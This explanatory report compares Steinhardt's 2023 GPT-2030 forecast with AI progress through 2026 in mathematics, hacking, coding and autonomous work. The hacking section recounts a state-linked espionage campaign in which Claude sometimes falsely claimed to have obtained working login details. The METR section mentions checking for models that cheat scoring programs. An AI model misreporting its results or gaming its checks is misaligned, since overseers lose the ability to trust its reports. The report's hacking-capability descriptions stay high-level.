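# Steinhardt's GPT-2030 forecast compared with AI progress from 2023 to 2026

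## What the 2023 forecast said and how it was made

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) forecasts what large language models will be able to do in 2030. Large language models are AI systems that learn by predicting what comes next in enormous collections of text. Steinhardt published the forecast on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 7 June 2023, about twelve weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, whose skill at programming and writing had surprised many people. He is an assistant professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and heads Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to the profile *Jacob Steinhardt* at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

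Steinhardt's forecast describes GPT2030, his name for a hypothetical successor to GPT-4 with the abilities, computing resources and speed he projected for the end of the decade. He put numbers on several of its properties, so the forecast can be compared with what has happened since.

### Extending the trend

AI progress had surprised Steinhardt before GPT-4 did. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several tests, including MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50%, as Steinhardt recalled in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). His own informal guesses had also been too low.

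Steinhardt thought people forecast by looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. He recommended first-order forecasting instead, which means measuring how fast progress has been, extending that rate forward, and then asking what might slow it down or speed it up. For GPT2030 he drew on scaling laws (the regular relations between a model's performance and its size, data and computation), projections of future computing power and data, the rate of improvement on particular tests, and the measured speed of existing models.

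The notes for his forecasting class, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, explain the idea with Covid. In February 2020 most people implicitly assumed that the end of March would look like the middle of February. Extending a straight line through recent British case counts would have predicted a rise. Extending a line through the logarithm of the counts, which assumes exponential growth, would have predicted many more cases by mid-March and been more accurate. But the forecaster has to pick the right variable. Extrapolating from the number of free intensive-care beds in late February would not have predicted the rise in cases.

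Trends also end, so extending them too far produces bad forecasts. On the same exponential line, everyone in the world would have been infected within four months, and if Tesla's revenue kept growing at its 2015–2020 rate, the company would make up more than half of the American economy by 2035. Steinhardt recommends looking for hard limits, such as the size of the population or the economy. He adds that growth often slows instead of stopping, and that most people underestimate how long trends last.

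The evidence on how well this works for AI is mixed. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts for two tests a year ahead, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, close to the middle. That is a good result, but it rests on only two forecasts over one year, and he admitted to having forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later reported a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, where the actual score was 40.7%. On the hacking test Cybench, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

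A forecast can be too low even when it allows for faster progress than the past trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives an example involving a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes about half the time. The past trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised the guess to 24 hours, in case the recent pace was faster than the long-run one, but conceded a month later that this was too low.

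Steinhardt's forecast drew two objections almost immediately, from opposite directions. One critic, who writes on Twitter as xuan, cited research in which transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, learned shortcuts to multi-step problems instead of the general procedure. She doubted that more data or computation would fix this. She accepted that models would get faster and run in many copies, but not that they would reach the superhuman skill Steinhardt forecast. One reply was that seven years is long enough for researchers to find better designs. That seems right, because past test scores already include gains from new methods, so extrapolating from them doesn't assume that today's method will suffice, though it does assume that researchers will keep inventing new ones.

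The other objection was that the forecast's own reasoning implied faster progress. If GPT2030 would greatly accelerate AI research, then a 2027 model should accelerate it somewhat, and GPT2030's abilities should arrive before 2030. Steinhardt later addressed a similar point in a LessWrong discussion of another AI trend. He argued that programmers' productivity had already been rising exponentially for about two years, so the measured trend included the effect and adding it again would count it twice. He had heard research engineers report threefold speedups. When others in the thread doubted the figure, he clarified that it applied to writing code, and that the engineers then had to wait for experiments to finish. His argument holds as long as AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, since a sudden jump would cause progress to depart from the measured trend.

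### The predictions

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at coding, hacking, mathematics, recalling facts and finding patterns in very large amounts of text. He thought it might also be superhuman at protein engineering if developers trained it on data like that used for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He saw no strong reason for abilities to plateau at human level, especially in areas such as mathematics, which people did not evolve to be good at.

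He also predicted that developers would train models on unfamiliar kinds of data, including molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images and perhaps brain scans. They were starting to run out of text, and customers in industries such as biotechnology would pay for a model that handled both their data and ordinary language. A model trained this way might have a strong intuitive grasp of stars or genes, including concepts that people lack, but still struggle with basic physical tasks.

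The quantities were these:

| Property of GPT2030 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of producing text | 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Work its copies could do with the computation spent on training | 1.8 million human-equivalent years | 0.4 to 10 million years |
| Learning shared among copies | 2,500 human-equivalent years a day | no range |
| Work before someone must reset or steer it | several human-equivalent days | no range |

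Human thinking speed here means 380 words a minute. The second row is based on the observation that anyone with the machines to train a model can then use them to run a great many copies of it. At five times human speed, those copies would finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. *How much is 1.8 million years of work* equates this output to that of about 40 million people working eight hours a day, five days a week, compared with about 30 million software engineers in the world.

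The forecast's ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so a calibrated forecaster would see half of all outcomes fall outside them. Steinhardt thought the ranges were probably too narrow, because he had worked out only the main course of events and had not allowed for possibilities he had failed to list. He called the main properties his median bet, meaning he thought reality was about as likely to exceed them as to fall short.

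### Which work it would change

A workforce of that size would not be able to do everything, and Steinhardt named three obstacles. First, GPT2030 would fail at some things people find easy and master others they find hard, so he preferred to think of it as a sped-up worker rather than a sped-up human. Second, simulated workers would still have to run experiments to collect data from the world, and working faster would not make a cell culture grow faster. The third obstacle is autonomy. In 2023 a model could produce a few thousand tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of a word by his count) before it got stuck and the quality collapsed. Steinhardt guessed that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days, though he called this estimate very rough. That would be a large improvement, but at five times human speed a person would still have to check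 in every several hours.

An early commenter thought this limit would not last long, because a model that can work reliably for a day on many different tasks has learned something general about staying on course and will quickly progress to working for weeks and months. Another reader replied that human employees also report to a manager every few days, because their idea of what the manager wants drifts, not because they can't continue. If that is the real reason for check-ins, better models would need them too.

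Steinhardt derived three conditions from the obstacles to identify the tasks that GPT2030 would change most. The model must be strong at the task relative to people. Any outside data the task needs must be quick and easy to collect. The work must also either split in advance into parts the model performs reliably or come with clear automatic feedback that keeps it on track.

Mathematics meets all of them, since it takes only thinking and writing, and mathematicians can tell when they have proved a theorem. The profession is also small, with about 3,000 members in the United States by Steinhardt's count, so he estimated that GPT2030 could simulate at least ten times the annual output of mathematicians every few days. Hacking nearly meets them, because an attacker finds out at once whether an exploit works. Testing an exploit means interacting with the target system, but a model could practise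 beforehand on open-source software. He therefore expected rapid, sophisticated attacks on many targets in parallel.

Steinhardt thought machine-learning research partly met the conditions. GPT2030 would write the code, run the experiments, and produce the plots and write-ups, while researchers would decide what was worth trying and judge the results. A graduate student in 2030 might then have the resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023. He thought the same applied to parts of social science, where much of the work is finding and labelling data. He expected physical skills to come more slowly, because robot data are expensive and people are good at moving about. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself.

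### Grading a 2030 forecast in 2026

Steinhardt does not appear to have graded his forecast. He republishes articles from Bounded Regret on LessWrong, and of the ten further posts listed there up to March 2025, none has a title that indicates a revision or a grade. He did correct an arithmetic error about sped-up copies that a reader reported. In November 2023 he described the forecast as "concrete (but very uncertain)" in *Forecasting AI (Overview)*. The same month, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), he repeated that the main abilities were roughly his median estimate for 2030, and this time included superhuman persuasion among them. The disaster scenarios in that essay required a stronger system, with human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world. He called it GPT2030++ and expected it in the "medium-term future", without giving a year. He therefore did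 not predict human-level planning for 2030.

In *Two Years In*, Steinhardt assessed other people's predictions for 2024 while it was still 2023, so he set out rules for judging a forecast before its date. A forecast was definitely bad, he wrote, if progress had already passed the predicted level. It was probably bad if current trends would carry the result far from the prediction, since a forecaster should leave some probability for trends continuing another year. It was arguably bad if it differed greatly from a later, better-informed forecast.

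Those rules suit predictions like "the score will be 80% in 2024", but several of Steinhardt's predictions are that GPT2030 will be superhuman at a particular skill. If a 2026 model is already superhuman at that skill, the grade should include both that the prediction came true and that it was too cautious about the pace of progress.

Where the forecast gives a number, this report compares progress with the path needed to reach it. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's training computation was enough for 130,000 human-equivalent years of work, and he predicted 1.8 million for 2030, about fourteen times as much. Late 2026 is roughly halfway between GPT-4's release and the middle of 2030, so with steady exponential growth the figure should by then have risen by the square root of fourteen, a factor of 3.7, to around 480,000 years. For shared learning, he guessed 125 years a day for GPT-4 and predicted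 2,500 for 2030, and the same calculation gives about 560 for late 2026.

The path a grader assumes for progress can determine whether a forecast looks accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario of fast AI progress, compared the growth of time horizons on coding tasks with two curves. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error. Steinhardt published end points but no curve, so the steady exponential is a grader's assumption. His predictions are also not independent. His estimates of work and of shared learning both depend on how much computation developers will use for training, so if that estimate is wrong, both will tend to be wrong.

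In his most exact prediction about mathematics, Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that GPT2030 would outperform the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, on five theorem statements chosen at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. GPT2030 would have to solve a larger share of the theorems than the median professor and take less than the median time on those it solved. Until someone runs this test, success elsewhere in mathematics is indirect evidence for the prediction, however strong.

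## Mathematics and hacking, where results can be checked automatically

Mathematics and hacking came closest to meeting Steinhardt's three conditions, mainly because a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked. A developer can let a model try a problem thousands of times and train it only on the successes, without a person checking each attempt. AI progress in both fields has outpaced the forecasts Steinhardt relied on.

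### From the Olympiad to FrontierMath

In 2023 the best evidence on mathematics came from competition problems. Google's Minerva model had scored 50% on the MATH benchmark, and Steinhardt cited two forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecasts predicted a MATH score of 92% by 2025 and an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, in 2028. OpenAI's o1 model passed the first forecast slightly early, scoring 94.8% in September 2024.

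In July 2025, three years earlier than forecast, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad, solving five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google DeepMind's system, and the system took up to three days to solve some of them. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

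FrontierMath is much harder. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The best score was 2% when forecasters began predicting scores for 2025, rose to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model, and reached 40.7% by the end of that year. On Tier 4 alone, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which would correspond to 40 correct answers on the tier's 41 unpublished problems.

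The old and new scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so some earlier models probably lost points for right answers. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it, but that doesn't seem to explain its models' scores. Over two runs on the old Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and five of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 87.8% on the corrected version.

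### The objection about shortcuts

These scores bear on xuan's objection that transformers learn shortcuts. She argued that a large enough network can fit any set of examples with special rules that match the real procedure on those examples but fail elsewhere, and that adding examples only produces more rules. She allowed an exception for intensive training on each step of the procedure, but thought that would require already knowing the procedure. One person replied that the proofs of hard limits ignored how people use transformers in practice, because even simple supporting software lets a transformer compute more.

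Reasoning training has since made that reply much stronger. Beginning with o1, developers trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps and rewarded the chains that ended in a correct answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so a model can carry out a procedure too long for a single pass through the network, even though nobody supplied that procedure in advance. It can also go back when something looks wrong.

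This doesn't prove that the models have stopped using shortcuts. But if a checker rejects every faulty proof, an unreliable prover can still produce reliable results, provided someone pays for enough attempts. The objection is strongest for work that can't be checked automatically, and Steinhardt expected the largest effects elsewhere.

### New theorems, and who found them

On FrontierMath, a program checks the final answer, such as a number or a formula. Steinhardt, however, expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. The strongest evidence for this prediction comes from previously unsolved problems.

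In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts this among AI's significant autonomous contributions to mathematics. The proof is 18 pages long. A later version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, is 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to include a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

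In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. A person chose the problem, which Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Several independent mathematicians verified the counterexample.

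Proving the Riemann hypothesis took much more human involvement. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude failed but improved a bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

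Nobody could have refereed that proof by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Members took the statement of the hypothesis from Lean's standard library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. They then ran several separately written checkers on the proof, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false result.

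People disagree about how much of this was Claude's work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the process for months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The failed attempt in August supports Marcus, but nobody has shown that a stronger model would need the same guidance. Many other results needed far less guidance. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

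### Successes without a denominator

Announcements like these leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* recounts a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies seldom disclose which problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. The famous problems a model solves might be ones that happen to suit it.

FrontierMath Erdős tests models on a list of problems chosen in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). With bigger budgets and repeated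 attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and two others only once in three tries.

The 3% score shows that breakthroughs of this kind were still uncommon in September. Steinhardt compared GPT2030 with most professional mathematicians, and a typical mathematician given three days would almost certainly have solved none of the 68 problems, so the score is not evidence against his claim. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than just finding a proof, as the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance result suggest.

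The Riemann hypothesis partly addresses the worry about selection, because people had named it in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as saying that it was the challenge people most often named as a warning sign, and that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

### The combinatorics bet

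Steinhardt's 50% bet, on five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, is about more ordinary mathematics. Nobody appears to have tested it. The closest equivalent is First Proof, whose contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also considered novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, so a correct argument alone was not enough to pass.

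First Proof had no competing professors and no time limit, and its seven successes are the combined total for four systems, so the best single system may have solved fewer. Even so, the bet's standard is low. Most of the mathematics faculty at San Diego do not work in combinatorics, and the median professor might well prove at most one of five theorems drawn from that journal, so a system that could prove half of them in a few hours would win easily. I would be surprised if Steinhardt's side lost today, but a fair trial would need papers that appeared after the model's training data ended and a time limit for the professors, which he did not set.

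### Has AI automated mathematics research?

Steinhardt also wrote that GPT2030 could automate almost all mathematics research, which is a much bigger claim because research includes choosing questions and understanding the answers. People still chose most of the questions in the 2026 results. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and Bloom selected the 68 problems for the benchmark.

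Understanding has also fallen behind. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician whose published criteria the Lean community used in its check, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses, but as of 22 November it proved none of them outright. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede define a proof as something people can share and learn from, and on that basis they deny that the code is one.

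The hypothesis is just as settled under their definition, but the definition identifies work that remains, since mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to find the next. AI can help with this work too. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems. When a 940-page human draft of a different Riemann proof appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Experts have also analyzed an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

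AI has probably already reached Steinhardt's 2030 level at proving stated theorems, but not at "almost all" of research. Most of what remains can't be checked automatically. The volume is also far below his estimate of ten times mathematicians' annual output every few days. If each American mathematician wrote even one paper a year, that would be about 30,000 papers, compared with OpenAI's 377 results in October.

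### Hacking

Hacking also gives instant feedback, as Steinhardt noted, and forecasters underestimated progress here more than in mathematics. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which contestants look for flaws in computer programs. When forecasters predicted the best score for the end of 2025, the best so far was 35%. Their median forecast was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in some forecasters' explanations. Some did not extrapolate the existing trend, noting that the tasks were hard. Others expected laboratories to withhold high scores because these might attract scrutiny.

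By September 2026 the older tests had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because a model may have read about old flaws during training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, about seven times the 5.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 39.0% is a better guide than the 100% to how well Astra can attack new software. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

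None of these scores has a human baseline, so they are not direct evidence that Astra is superhuman. The expert assessments are stronger evidence. With its safeguards off, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to take control of hardened browsers, which few people can do. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical" under its safety framework and had delayed the release because of it. Steinhardt's prediction looks close to fulfilled for finding and exploiting flaws, but less clearly so for running a whole attack.

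*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a hacking campaign from that year. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions, but it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The campaign attacked targets in parallel, as Steinhardt expected, five years earlier than he forecast, but it still needed people to direct it and check Claude's claims.

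### Attack against defence

Several early readers of the forecast objected that defenders would have the same tools. One argued that someone who spends ten hours securing a system may lose to an attacker who spends a hundred, but that the attacker's chances get worse if AI raises those figures to 1,000 and 100,000. With that much effort, the reader reasoned, the defender eventually runs out of flaws to fix and can even prove the software correct. There is no opponent in mathematics, so a model's skill there leads more directly to results.

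Others replied that a fix protects only those who install it. Many people run outdated software, and some manufacturers of routers and similar devices cannot update what they have sold. Attackers can also move faster than large organisations. One reader suggested giving defenders access to new models first, and OpenAI has done something similar with Astra. At launch the public version would help review and patch code but refuse to write demonstration exploits, and OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions through a programme for defenders.

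An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Defenders had found the flaws first, as the objectors would have hoped, but word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, as TechTarget recounted in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

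By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That favours the defenders, although some had to take part of their service offline to stay safe. PHP also has active maintainers who can issue a fix quickly. A flaw in a router that its manufacturer no longer updates would be harder to defend against.

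## Programming, research and how long models can work unaided

### From contests to real code

Programming contests, like formal proofs, offer automatic feedback, because a computer runs each submission against hidden tests. In 2023 models were still mediocre at them. DeepMind's AlphaCode was level with the median competitor on Codeforces, a contest website that rates entrants much as chess players are rated. GPT-4 did worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5%. On APPS, a harder set of problems, the best score had recently risen from 7.8% to 25.5%. The median forecast on Metaculus was that a model would reach 80% in 2027, a score that Steinhardt thought would beat all but the very best people.

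Models reached that standard on Codeforces by the end of 2024. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives o1 a rating of 1,673, better than 89% of competitors, and o3 a rating of 2,724, better than 99.8%. *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the September 2025 final of the ICPC, the top university contest, where the best human team solved 11. The APPS forecast is harder to check because developers now use newer tests, but a system that beats every team at the ICPC would probably have met it. Steinhardt's prediction of superhuman coding came true in contests about five years early.

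Most programmers spend their time changing large programs that already exist, which contests don't test. SWE-bench Verified comes closer, with 500 tasks that each start from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model gets the code from before the programmers dealt with the request and must edit it so that hidden tests pass, without breaking anything that worked before. GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks when OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% that October, and Claude Opus 4.5 80.9% in November 2025.

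Scores above that level mean little. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them. These tests can easily reject a correct solution, and they affect about one in six tasks across the whole benchmark. The leading models had also seen some of the fixes during training.

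A change can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They rejected half of the passing changes they reviewed for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026). If the same share applied to Opus 4.5, it would have produced an acceptable change on about 40% of tasks, not 81%. However, human contributors normally get comments and a chance to revise, which the benchmark doesn't allow.

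Newer tests still separate the best models, but not by much. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a 70 and GPT-6 Astra a 67 on its index of coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs by themselves). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the same order on Epoch AI's software index, although Astra set a record on the mathematics index. Neither comparison includes people, so they can't show whether the models are superhuman at ordinary software work.

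### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by estimating each model's time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt them with the same instructions as the AI. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and relies on estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the task's length, *t*:

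*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, the task must be shorter than *h* by a factor of 4^(1/*b*), which is 4 if *b* is 1 and 16 if *b* is one half. A model whose success falls off gradually can therefore have a long 50% horizon and a very short 80% horizon.

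The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's estimates have grown enormously since GPT-4:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
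| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's designers. The last row comes from METR's November update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information. METR changed its set of tasks between these measurements, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold in 42 months, doubling every four and a half months.

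The growth has also sped up. METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found a doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the estimate rose to tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable part of computing budgets, but the November figure was still 3.6 months.

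Measurements for the most capable models are very uncertain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. METR's November update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The lengths of these tasks are also estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

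### What Steinhardt meant by several days

Steinhardt's estimate of "several human-equivalent days" refers to how much a model can think and write before it gets stuck, while a time horizon measures how hard a task it can finish. A time horizon of a working week therefore doesn't by itself show that his estimate was met more than three years early. METR says that a horizon is not the time an agent can act alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a model might finish a 40-hour task in one afternoon. It might also spend a week solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which METR would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

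At Steinhardt's estimated human thinking speed of 500 tokens a minute, three full days come to about 2 million tokens, compared with the few thousand that models managed in 2023. Latent.Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single session. At human speed, one billion tokens would take nearly four years of round-the-clock thinking.

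That count is one newsletter's impression, not a measurement, and it may include text the model only read. Still, it is several hundred times Steinhardt's estimate, so models have probably passed that estimate if he meant only how long they work before getting stuck. But a model can keep working sensibly and still produce the wrong thing, and Steinhardt also expected people to steer it. The success rate on real work is better evidence of how much steering models need.

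### Shorter horizons inside the companies

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with data on the research tasks its staff give to agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be a few hours at most, about a tenth to a twentieth of METR's figure of a working week.

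The gap is much larger at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Naam concludes that METR's chart, and forecasts such as AI 2027 that extend similar curves, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice and how soon it could improve itself.

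The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and it describes the best model from any company. When Naam uses estimates for the same models that OpenAI and Google tested internally, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the remaining difference arises because METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project. METR thinks they take longer than professionals who do know it, so the same work would count as a shorter task inside OpenAI.

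Critics have also pointed out that employees may ask for something impossible, whereas benchmark designers check that their tasks can be done. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. Impossible requests would therefore lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one, and the internal data show a steep drop between the two, from a few hours to 12 minutes. Nobody outside the companies knows how many requests are impossible, so it is unclear how much of the gap they explain.

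Naam's evidence on growth is harder to explain away. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and a constant difference between benchmarks and real work would not explain this, because it would delay the trend without changing its slope. The evidence covers only four months at one company, but it fits METR's own finding that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It also fits the complaint about unrealistic tasks in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

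The internal data are also closer to what Steinhardt had in mind, since they show how often a person has to step in. By that standard, models in late 2026 cannot yet reliably do several days of work unsupervised. But his forecast is for 2030, and even at half the pace METR currently measures, a horizon of three hours would grow to 40 hours in a little over two years.

### Running experiments and judging them

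In September 2026 OpenAI described almost exactly the arrangement that Steinhardt had predicted for machine-learning research, in which models run the experiments while people choose and judge them. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. According to the data from November, the intern fails about half the time on tasks of a few hours.

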